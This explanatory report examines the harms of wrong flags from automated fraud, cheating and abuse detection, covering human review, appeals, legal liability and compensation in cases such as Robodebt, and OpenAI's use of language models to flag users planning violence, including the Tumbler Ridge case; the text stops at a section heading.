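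### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, 600 of them correctly. The table compares three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Guilty people cleared | Innocent people cleared | Share of remaining flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules one flag in ten at random | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Overrules mostly correct flags | 90 | 10 | 57% |
| Checks independent evidence | 30 | 240 | 78% |

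Two of these reviewers overrule 100 flags each, yet one leaves precision unchanged and the other lowers it. An operator could still present those overruled flags as proof that its staff think for themselves. To know whether review works, the operator has to check which flags its staff overrule, not just how many.

Reviewers who do well have evidence that the automated system did not use. In the pilot of Britain's child benefit check, staff looked up payroll records and cleared hundreds of people whom the travel data had wrongly flagged. Rereading the travel data more carefully would not have helped, because it lacked some of their journeys. Google's reviewers had no such outside evidence when they looked at a father's medical photos without the clinic's messages.

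An explanation of the flag does not replace such evidence, and it made no difference to the Dutch officers' trust in the recommendations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which tested explanations in simulated parole decisions, reached a more favourable conclusion. Reviewers who are told that a system treats groups unequally may well make fairer decisions overall, but that information doesn't show whether a particular claimant left the country.

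*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag and corrects 80% of the real errors reviewed. At that speed, one person could review 1,000 flags in about 83 hours. Five minutes may be enough to check a sum against a case file, but not to reach a former employer. If each flag took an hour, they would take one person about six months. An operator that counts on five-minute reviews is in effect choosing not to look for most outside evidence. Time pressure may also make people rely more heavily on the system, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

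Reviewers also need the authority to overrule a flag and no reason to fear using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not hurt a reviewer's career when she has targets for the number of cases she handles. If she clears a guilty person who is later caught, her name is on the file, but nobody finds out that she confirmed a wrong flag if the person never appeals. *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly. But if managers hold a reviewer accountable only for missed fraud, she has a reason to confirm every flag.

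Training may help reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public changed their answers after receiving advice. The public switched more often in every condition. The cadets paid more attention to signs that the advice deserved confidence, such as error rates and testing, than to whether it came from a person or a machine. Their training may be the reason, but the study did not test this.

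The EU's AI Act names automation bias as a risk to human oversight, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests going further by training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. An operator could also add such cases to the ordinary queue without telling reviewers. If staff cleared only 10 of 50 people known to be innocent, the operator would learn that its human review misses most wrong flags.

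### Who appeals and who wins

People who appeal often win, even when few decisions overall are corrected. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), which reprints the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, gives figures for American disability benefits in the 1970s. A claimant could ask for a reconsideration on paper and then appeal to a hearing. Of the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed, 58.6% were reversed. But reversals at all stages came to only 12.2% of all denials, and those after reconsideration to 3.3%. If these figures describe the same group, only about 56 of every 1,000 denied claimants went beyond reconsideration, and 33 of them won.

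The Court was cautious about drawing strong conclusions from such reversal rates because claimants could add new evidence at any time, and about 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. A reversal therefore did not necessarily mean that the first decision had been careless. Losing an appeal does not prove guilt either, since a Robodebt victim who could not find five-year-old payslips might have lost despite owing nothing.

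It is tempting to apply the success rate to everyone. Suppose an operator flags 1,000 people, 60 appeal, and 36 win. If appeals always reach the right answer, then

number of innocent people flagged = 36 / a

where a is the share of innocent people who appeal. The operator knows the 36 but not a.

| Share of innocent people who appeal | Innocent people among the 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 96% |
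| 50% | 72 | 93% |
| 20% | 180 | 82% |
| 6% | 600 | 40% |

Applying the 60% success rate to all 1,000 people gives the bottom row. That would be right only if innocent people appealed no more often than guilty ones, which is unlikely because innocent people have a better chance of winning. An operator that treats everyone who doesn't appeal as guilty gets the top row, which is also unlikely to be right because innocent people have many reasons not to appeal.

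More appeals data won't settle whether human review and appeals protect the wrongly flagged. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, notes that past decisions affect which outcomes can be observed, and relies on randomised audits for evidence about when automation is safe.

Winning also seems to depend on access to the evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists legal challenges to government benefit systems by how much access the challengers had. Challengers in Idaho and Arkansas had full access and succeeded, while an administrative challenge to Indiana's welfare automation had none and failed. But in California, people whom an anti-fraud system had locked out of unemployment benefits got the lockouts reversed without such access. A strong case may also persuade a court to order disclosure, so access may not be why challengers who had it won.

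### Whether to ask before acting

An appeal that succeeds after a year does little for someone who could not pay the rent in the second month. *Mathews v. Eldridge* concerned what the government must do before it stops someone's benefits. In March 1972 George Eldridge, who received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain, got a questionnaire about his health and answered that he had not improved. The state agency consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended. He disputed part of its account in writing, but his benefits stopped after July.

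Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required one before the government could end welfare payments, which may be a person's only means of living while they wait. In Eldridge's case it set out three things for courts to weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
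- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The Court ruled against him. It reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so stopping them would usually do less harm than stopping welfare, though it conceded that the wait for a final decision exceeded a year. It also reasoned that a hearing would add little accuracy because doctors' written reports decided most cases, and that nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if benefits continued until then.

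The decision gives less support than its outcome suggests for stopping payments before people can respond. Eldridge received the agency's reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer before his money stopped. The families whose payments Britain's tax authority suspended in 2025 got none of these in advance.

To illustrate the test, imagine an agency that pays families $500 a month regardless of income. It flags 1,000 families as ineligible, 600 of them correctly, immediately suspends them all and takes two months to resolve their cases. It could instead send a notice first and wait a month, which would cost $50 a case in staff time and let 300 of the 400 wrongly flagged families clear themselves. A third option is to follow the notice with a hearing for the remaining 700 families, at $400 each, which would take two more months and clear another 40.

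| Before suspending anyone | Innocent families suspended | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | – |
| Notice and a month to reply | 100 | $350,000 |
| Notice, then a hearing | 60 | $1.23 million |

The notice costs about $1,170 for each innocent family spared a suspension, mostly because ineligible families receive $300,000 in payments during the extra month. That is a lot to spend to protect a well-off family that would get its $1,000 back anyway, but not to protect one that would fall behind on rent. If the agency later recovered half of the extra payments, the figure would drop to about $670. The hearing costs $22,000 for each further family it spares, which is hard to justify unless the agency also plans to accuse people of fraud. Under the test, these numbers support roughly what Eldridge got, which was a warning and a chance to reply but no hearing.

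A real court's calculation would be less exact than the table's. The Court said that financial cost alone is not decisive, and that officials' good-faith judgement about fair procedures deserves substantial weight. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the test emphasises questions of technique rather than value. The table illustrates this objection because it counts a hearing as useful only when it changes the result. People may also want a chance to answer an accusation in person, whatever the result.

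### Citron's argument about software

In *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law article, Citron argues that the *Mathews* test goes wrong when a computer makes the decision, because the court would count all of the cost of finding a fault but only a tiny fraction of the benefit. Suppose it costs $50,000 to have an expert find out why a program cut off one family's $500 benefit. A court looking at that case alone would refuse to require this. But if the same fault affects 400 families a year, finding it costs $125 a family in the first year, and correcting the software for later cases costs almost nothing.

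She describes faults of this kind in Colorado's benefits software, which held breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that the law did not allow. A patient who won an appeal would get her own coverage back, but the software would still reject others. Similarly, officials later kept using Robodebt's formula after losing at the tribunal.

Citron's remedies begin with notice, because people can't answer an accusation without knowing the issue, the evidence and how the agency reached its decision. Some systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits without warning. She would also require every automated system to keep an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each small step of a decision and who entered the facts. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) confirms that missing audit trails made decisions about benefits difficult to challenge.

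The law normally disqualifies a hearing officer who has a personal stake in the case, but it still treats one who trusts software too much as impartial. She also argues that agencies should train hearing officers to recognise automation bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on an automated decision. Written explanations would also give the next reviewer reasoning to check.

An audit trail works best for fixed rules. If a Robodebt letter had included the line "annual income divided by 26", a claimant with seasonal work could have seen the mistake. A classifier's score has no such line to dispute, but the operator can still disclose which essay or photo the system flagged, what else it considered and what evidence would clear the person. For many wrongly flagged people, that would be enough to challenge the flag.

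### The cost of delay

Review and appeals also protect the guilty while they are under way. An ineligible claimant collects another month's money, someone who cheated has time to fabricate drafts, and an abuser who receives a warning can delete evidence or hurt a child again. The Supreme Court added that the cost of protecting undeserving claimants may come "out of the pockets of the deserving", because welfare budgets are limited.

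How much this matters depends on what can happen during the wait. Let W be the harm that a guilty person would do in that time, and S the harm that immediate action would do to an innocent one. If p is the probability of guilt, acting first does less expected harm when

p > S / (S + W)

For a suspected essay, W is close to zero because a university can correct a grade or withhold a degree after hearing the student. It therefore has almost no reason to penalize the student before the hearing. For suspected child abuse, W is very large, and police may be right to act on a modest probability without warning anyone. For benefits, W falls in between because each month's loss is limited and the agency may recover some of it.

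An operator can also impose a partial penalty. A platform could immediately block the sharing of a disputed photo but let its owner keep using email, and an agency could withhold part of a payment. These measures need a time limit, because urgency justifies them only while someone is still investigating.

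## Who is legally liable for a wrong flag?

Under Australian, British, American and EU law, a person who is wrongly flagged has to show that someone broke a particular obligation, such as one in a contract or a data protection law, to get compensation. That obligation also determines which losses count. Refunds are easier to win, because someone reclaiming their own money usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A person can therefore get all their money back and still have no claim for time spent ill or out of work.

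### Governments

A government that takes money without legal authority generally has to return it. Robodebt's victims made a claim on this basis, known as unjust enrichment, in 2019. The Federal Court of Australia approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Under that settlement, the government agreed to court declarations about its debt decisions without admitting liability.

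To claim for harm beyond the lost money, the Robodebt victims first relied on negligence, which requires a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to find that an agency owes this duty to everybody whose benefits it calculates. The victims later claimed misfeasance in public office, which avoided this difficulty but required proof of what officials knew. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach said that the claim concerned five senior officials and that a trial would have depended largely on their states of mind. If the victims had proved the officials' wrongdoing, he thought it would have been easy to make the government pay, because an employer is normally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work. This rule gives victims a defendant that can afford to pay, but it also means that the officials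 don't pay the compensation themselves.

American claimants can argue that a government took their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond, but immunity limits these claims. Federal courts usually can't order a state to pay damages, and individual officials are immune unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Michigan's claimants succeeded against the state because its highest court let them sue under the state constitution.

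Even a successful due process claim may be worth little. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), which concerned students suspended without proper hearings, the US Supreme Court held that a student who could not prove actual injury from the unfair procedure should receive no more than a dollar.

English law has no general right to damages for an unlawful official decision. The £3,200 that Britain's tax authority, HMRC, paid to families whose benefits it had wrongly suspended was discretionary. Such payments spare people a lawsuit, but the body that caused the harm decides how much to pay. Under intense political pressure, the Dutch government also promised parents recognised as victims at least €30,000, more than ordinary damages claims would have required.

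### Universities and private platforms

A student can sue a university for breaking its published procedures if those procedures form part of a contract. Contract damages mainly cover financial loss, so a student who was miserable for six months but kept their place may have little to claim. Platforms write their own contracts, which typically allow them to close accounts and limit what they owe for mistakes.

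Discrimination claims can cover distress, but only if the person can connect the flag to a characteristic such as disability or ethnic origin. Many countries also prohibit rules that disadvantage a protected group without good justification, even if nobody intended that result. To use such a law against a detector, a student would need error rates for different groups, which the vendor may not have published.

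A false accusation of cheating can be defamatory because it damages a person's reputation. But the law usually protects someone who honestly reports a suspicion to a person with a legitimate reason to hear it. A professor who sends a detector score to the integrity office is probably safe even if the score is wrong, but has much less protection if they post the score online or know it is wrong.

### Child-abuse reports in the United States

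Reporting someone to the authorities for child abuse can do far more damage than a detector score, but US law shields platforms from most lawsuits over the reports they must make to NCMEC, the national clearing house. The shield, section 2258B of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, has exceptions for intentional misconduct and for "actual malice", which in defamation law includes reckless disregard for the truth.

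William Lawshe's case tests how far the protection extends. He kept legal adult pornography in Verizon's cloud storage, which Synchronoss ran. Software matched two of his pictures with entries on a list of suspected child abuse images. NCMEC had tagged one entry "apparent" and the other "unconfirmed", which it uses when the person's age is unclear. Synchronoss reported both. According to Lawshe, the company's report on the unconfirmed picture falsely stated that Synchronoss had viewed the whole image and that the image showed a prepubescent child. That report led to his arrest.

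In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, assuming Lawshe's allegations were true, dismissed some of his claims in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc* and let others proceed. It dismissed the claims about the picture tagged "apparent" because the law had required Synchronoss to report that match, which made the company immune even though the picture showed an adult. The claims about the picture tagged "unconfirmed" survived because the tag alone did not make a crime apparent to the companies. The court added that falsely claiming to have looked at a picture could amount to actual malice. It distinguished mistaken reports, which Congress wanted to protect, from unfounded ones.

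In *Can Providers Be Sued for Mistaken CSAM Reports?*, the law firm Perkins Coie answers "maybe" and expects a single trial court's early decision to matter to any provider that relies on image matching. But other judges need not follow that decision.

The ruling would probably not have helped the two fathers whom Google reported over medical photos. Google's reviewers had looked at the photos, and an explicit picture of a child's genitals can look like a crime even when it isn't one, so the reports had a basis even though they were mistaken. Section 2258B protects reporting and preserving evidence, but it doesn't cover refusing to return a person's email after the police have cleared him. For the closed accounts, Google could still rely on its terms of service and on Section 230, a 1996 law that platforms regularly use to defeat lawsuits over removed content and closed accounts.

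Section 230 also protects platforms that don't look for abuse. Two people using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple for failing to stop the spread of abuse images on iCloud, its storage service. A judge dismissed the case on July 14, 2026 and said that lawmakers should be the ones to protect children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the claims failed because they treated Apple as the publisher of its users' files, which Section 230 forbids. It also predicts an appeal.

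These rules leave most of the harm with people who had no say in the scanning, namely children in images that go undetected because a platform chose not to search, and people like Lawshe who are wrongly reported. A platform can be fined hundreds of thousands of dollars for knowingly failing to report abuse it has found. It is not liable for choosing not to search, and it is usually not liable for a required report that turns out to be wrong.

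### Vendors

A vendor's contract is normally with the operator, so a student who has never bought anything from Turnitin can't sue it for failing to deliver an accurate detector. The student could sue for negligence, but courts in common-law countries seldom award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The student would also have to show that the software caused the harm, and the vendor can argue that the professor who acted on the score caused it.

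Disclaimers strengthen this defence. Turnitin's warning against using a score as the only basis for punishment doesn't bind a student who never agreed to it, but it helps Turnitin argue that the university misused the product. A university that had to compensate a student could in principle try to recover the money from a vendor that misstated its error rate, but software contracts often limit such claims. Michigan's claimants sued the companies behind the state's fraud-detection system, but the $20 million settlement came from the state.

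### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against anyone who controls the use of their data, even without a contract between them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

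The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) held that a vendor that calculates a credit score is itself making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its method secret, and argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. In practice, lenders nearly always refused applicants with poor scores. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have learned how it came about, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her and the lender did not know.

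A university that almost always punishes students with high AI scores would be in a similar position to that lender, even if a professor signs each decision. One that seriously considers drafts and other evidence would have a better argument that Article 22 does not apply. The vendor may avoid liability in either case. SCHUFA was a controller under the GDPR because it chose whose data to score and for what purpose. A vendor that scores essays on a university's instructions is usually a processor, with fewer duties, so the university would be responsible for the score as well as the punishment.

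People also have a right to a usable explanation. An Austrian phone company rejected a customer for a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling, states that the customer is entitled to an explanation of which personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see.

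In a benefit check, the agency could tell a mother that it would not have flagged her if its records had included her ferry journey home, so she would know which ticket to look for.

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation, including for distress. In March 2026, in a case involving the optician Brillen Rottler, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that this right covers an unlawful refusal to let people see their data. The claimant has to prove an infringement, actual damage, and a causal link between them. National courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but simply alleging fear is not enough. The court also let companies refuse a data access request made only to create a compensation claim. Reed Smith's *ECJ tightens rules on GDPR injunctions and damages* explains that negative emotions can count as damage and that the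 amount does not depend on how badly the company behaved.

Courts can award substantial damages for harm to a person's reputation. In October 2025 an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a Greek scientist €50,000 because the EU's anti-fraud office had unlawfully disclosed personal information about her in a press release, according to Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*. The firm expects claimants to cite the award in GDPR cases, but sees strong arguments against applying it to private companies, which come under different legislation.

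The main weakness of Article 82 of the GDPR is that a wrong flag does not necessarily infringe the regulation, which mostly compensates people for unlawful handling of data. An agency could have legal authority for a check, use accurate records, explain the result and have trained staff review it, yet still wrongly suspend a family's benefit. The family might then have no claim under the GDPR.

Politicians are also reconsidering these rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change that campaigners thought would weaken Article 22. An early draft from member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital rights group EDRi. The wider package was still before the member states and the European Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

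### The EU's rules on AI and defective products

The AI Act requires operators and vendors of "high-risk" systems to take precautions such as testing accuracy, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. High-risk uses include deciding who keeps public benefits and monitoring students for cheating during tests. It is less clear whether checking an essay written at home counts. An amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for such uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

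The Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not create a right to damages. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make damages claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. This might have helped people who lost income in countries where the law already compensates that loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

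A new Product Liability Directive did become law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and it treats software as a product, including cloud software. A claimant has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer or proof that it was careless. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage. The table applies the definitions in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) to losses that a wrong flag can cause.

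| Loss after a wrong flag | Does it count as damage? |
|---|---|
| Benefits, wages or a job lost because of the accusation | No |
| A damaged reputation | No |
| Discrimination or loss of privacy | No |
| Depression or another medically recognised illness | Yes |
| Wages lost because that illness made work impossible | Yes |
| Personal photos that the software destroyed | Yes, unless the owner can get them back for free |

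Lost wages appear twice because the reason for the loss matters. If a nursing student loses a job offer because her transcript shows an unresolved accusation, the directive excludes her lost wages as pure economic loss. If the accusation makes her clinically depressed and she can't work, the directive covers her lost wages because they result from an injury. The directive's list does not include lost reputation. A person can still sue under other laws for pure economic loss or lost reputation, with the difficulties already described.

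The photo rule might have helped a European father in the position of the two Google reported, but he would face several objections. Locking an account is not the same as destroying data, the directive excludes data used even partly for work, and Google could argue that its reviewers' decision, rather than defective software, caused the loss.

Proving a defect would be difficult too. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a vendor states that its detector wrongly flags 1 in 200 honest essays, and the detector has that error rate in use, a court might find no defect. A vendor could also argue that its score is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

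Other provisions favour the claimant. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so a warning not to rely on a score alone may not protect a vendor that knows universities rely on it alone. A vendor cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and an operator's careless use of the software doesn't reduce that liability. If a vendor defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the software is defective, though the vendor can rebut this. A court can also presume a defect if the software breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. The AI Act's high-risk duties might count as such rules, but they have been postponed, so claimants cannot yet make that argument.

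### What wrongly flagged people have received

The table compares what people received in the main cases. The number of people who shared the Michigan settlement is too uncertain to calculate an average payment.

| Case | Payer | Refund | Compensation | Average per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, first settlement | Australian government | About A$751 million, outside the settlement | A$112 million | About A$260 |
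| Robodebt, second settlement | Australian government | – | A$475 million | About A$3,800 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Dutch government | Part of the award | Just over €1.7 billion, including refunds | About €40,400 |
| UK child benefit | HMRC | Withheld benefit | £3,200 | About £63 |
| Michigan unemployment benefits | State of Michigan | About $21 million | $20 million | – |
| Newby v Adelphi | – | None | None | – |
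| Google and the two fathers | – | Accounts not restored | None | – |

Dividing A$475 million among the roughly 125,000 registered claimants, a number that The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) also gives, produces the A$3,800. The A$3,800 is an upper limit on the likely average, because deducting the litigation funder's A$35 million would reduce it to about A$3,500.

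The Dutch average is more than ten times the Australian one, even before converting the currencies, partly because it includes refunds and the Australian figure does not. Dutch parents also tended to face larger debts. Chermaine Leysner's came to more than €100,000, whereas the average Robodebt demand was about A$4,070. The Dutch government made a political choice to set a high minimum payment, while Robodebt's claimants settled for less than they might have won to avoid the risk of losing.

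The British average is the most misleading because it covers only the 51 people who applied successfully, out of more than 14,000 families whose payments were wrongly suspended. HMRC's compensation comes to about 23 pence per family if spread across all of them. The two Robodebt settlements come to about A$1,250 for each of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts, after deducting the first settlement's legal costs and the funder's A$35 million.

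Comparing compensation with refunds avoids some of these problems. In Robodebt, compensation from both settlements equals about 72% of the money refunded, though people waited up to a decade for it. In Michigan, it equals about 95%, before lawyers' fees. If each wrongly suspended British family had lost only £100 in benefit, HMRC's compensation would equal about 0.2% of the total lost. A low ratio can be fair when payments resume quickly and nobody falls ill, but HMRC never measured the harm well enough to show that this happened.

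### Proposals to move the cost

The simplest proposal is strict liability, which would make an operator pay for the harm its wrong flags cause, however careful it had been. The operator would then weigh all of that harm when deciding whether to act on a flag. The Product Liability Directive rests on a similar idea, since a manufacturer is better placed than its customers to reduce the risk or spread its cost.

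Strict liability works best when everybody can eventually agree on who was innocent. Investigators can usually establish where a family lives, but they often can't prove who wrote an essay. An operator that owes money only when it clears somebody has a reason not to clear them, so an outside body would have to decide when payment is due. It could require payment whenever the operator acted without enough evidence. Some guilty people would then receive money, as critics say happened in the Dutch scheme, but the operator could not avoid paying by leaving cases unresolved.

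Fixed no-fault payments would cost less to run. The administrators of Robodebt's second settlement, which combines fixed payments with individual assessments, estimate that it will cost A$56.9 million to run, or about A$455 per registered claimant. Some EU countries already have no-fault compensation for people harmed by medicines that were not defective.

Even a small automatic payment could change an operator's decisions. If HMRC had owed £100 to every family whose benefit it wrongly stopped, it would have paid about £1.4 million, roughly 2% of the £60 million it expects to save. HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the process, where it later cleared 5,327 people. Paying them £100 each would have cost about £530,000, while checking all 23,794 cases first would have cost about £100,000, assuming ten minutes per case at £25 an hour. The early check would therefore have saved HMRC money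 with automatic payments, but it looked like an expense when the total compensation bill was £3,200.

A flat payment undercompensates people with serious losses, so they would need the option of claiming more. Like the Dutch penalties for delay, it will also change little unless the operator bears the cost and can improve.

Making officials personally accountable addresses the problem that taxpayers usually pay for decisions they did not make. But few officials could afford to compensate hundreds of thousands of people, and the threat of ruin might deter good ones from taking the job. If liability depends on what an official knew, it can also give officials a reason not to ask. Misfeasance partly deals with this because it covers reckless indifference as well as knowledge, but recklessness is hard to prove. A more practical rule would require a named official to sign an estimate of the error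 rate and any legal warnings before a scheme begins. Under that rule, a named HMRC official would have had to sign off on moving the payroll check.

An operator could instead pay a fee for each flag into a fund for people who turn out to be innocent. To cover the expected harm,

fee per flag = (1 − precision) × average harm from a wrong flag

If a wrong flag does £500 of harm on average, the operator of a system with 90% precision would pay a fee of £50 per flag, and the operator of one with 8% precision would pay £460. Insurance could have the same effect if insurers set premiums this way. Both the fee and the insurance depend on random audits, because operators reporting their own precision have a reason to exaggerate it. A flat fee per flag would discourage correct flags as much as wrong ones.

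Vendors could contribute by guaranteeing their published error rates. If a detector with an advertised false positive rate of 1% flagged 3% of honest essays, the vendor would pay for the extra false flags. The university would still pay for its choice to punish people based on a flag. This divides the cost according to what each can control, but both must accept a test of the detector's error rate on writing like that of the university's students.

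### When liability discourages useful screening

The strongest argument against all these proposals is that operators might stop searching for abuse images. Verizon and Synchronoss told the Florida court that requiring them to investigate unconfirmed matches would discourage platforms from moderating content. The judge replied that many companies already have people look at images before reporting them. This reply addresses the complaint that review is impractical, but not the worry that a company could save money by ending its searches, which US law allows. Review also exposes abuse images to more people, and each additional viewer further violates the child's privacy.

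Strict liability for child-abuse reports would therefore be risky as long as scanning is voluntary. The rule in *Lawshe* is safer, because a platform can largely avoid liability by looking at unconfirmed images and not lying about whether it did. But that rule still leaves people like the two fathers without compensation when a platform makes an honest mistake. A public fund could pay them without giving platforms a reason to stop scanning, and there is a fair argument for using taxpayers' money, since the public benefits from the reports.

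The argument is much weaker for accounts that stay closed after the police have cleared their owners. By then the platform has already made its report, so a duty to return someone's emails and unrelated photos would not deter reporting. Modest payments would not end benefit checks that save far more than they cost, either. Universities are more likely to stop using detectors, because catching a cheat earns them little money and one lawsuit can be expensive. Some would switch to supervised exams, which catch many of the same cheats but can be harder on students with anxiety or a disability.

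## Where do language models already judge what people do?

OpenAI uses language models to help find ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Its staff review the flagged conversations, ban some of the users and report a few to the police. The company appears to report far more people now than it did before February 2026, when a user it had banned but not reported killed eight people in Canada. No publicly known case shows that it reported someone harmless, but it publishes too little for anyone to rule that out.

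### A rule, a record and a verdict

An operator sets up a language-model judge by writing an instruction that contains the rule, any definitions and the answer format. A program sends the model this instruction with the record of what the person did, then acts on the verdict, for instance by queuing the case for a reviewer.

Suppose a rule forbids threatening a real person, and a user writes, "I'm going to kill my brother, he ate my birthday cake." A filter that searches for violent words would flag the message. A trained classifier might score it at 0.4, and the operator's threshold would determine whether that counts as a flag. A language-model judge might return "no violation" with the explanation that people often exaggerate this way. If the operator later decides to forbid joking threats too, it can rewrite one sentence of the judge's instructions, whereas a classifier would need new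 examples and more training.

The same flexibility makes the threshold harder to control. Raising a classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 can only reduce the number of people it flags. Changing "might be a threat" to "is clearly a threat" in a prompt should have a similar effect, but the operator can't tell how large it is without running both versions on the same cases, and the model may flag some people only under the stricter wording. If the operator asks the model for a percentage instead, they still have to check whether nine in ten of the people it rates at 90% are guilty.

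### How OpenAI reviews conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Its automated tools include classifiers, blocklists and "reasoning models", which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI does not disclose how many flags each kind of tool produces or what instructions the reasoning models receive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the judging language models do. The company also acts on reports from other people, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*.

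Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and consider the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts. Users can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". That wording is poor because the review should look for mistakes.

The deeper investigation uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user can meet that standard without mentioning a target, weapon or time.

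A flag can also have milder consequences. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will share less information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI has also given ChatGPT "safety summaries", which supply context about risks that emerge over time. OpenAI reports that users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without these summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but it doesn't show what happens to a novelist whose chats appear to contain warning signs. The novelist would lose little, but might never learn why the answers had become more limited and so couldn't appeal.

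### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Managers decided against it, but OpenAI banned the account. A spokesperson later said the chats had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which was then the threshold for alerting police.

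On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25 others before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered only after her name became public that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

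OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed the second account in a letter to the Canadian government on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and that under the new criteria it would report the account it had banned. The company had begun working on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so probably before the attack. The letter does not mention anyone applying the new criteria to users whom OpenAI had already banned for violence. That check would have taken relatively little work, since they are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

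Reporting Van Rootselaar's chats to the police might not have prevented the attack. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), local police already knew she was unstable, because they had been called to her home after she started a fire. She had also apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. If the police had seen her chats too, they might have recognised the danger, or they might have visited her and left.

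The 2025 decision is also hard to judge without knowing how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody. Suppose 1,000 accounts a year cause this much concern, and one belongs to a future attacker. Suppose also that preventing the attack does 10,000 times as much good as a mistaken police visit does harm. If a visit always stopped the attack, OpenAI should report all 1,000 people. But if a visit stopped only one attack in 20, the expected benefit of reporting them all would equal the harm of 500 mistaken visits, and there would be 999. These numbers are invented, but the case for reporting depends heavily on what the police can do with a report.

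### From 15 reports a year to 200 in three months

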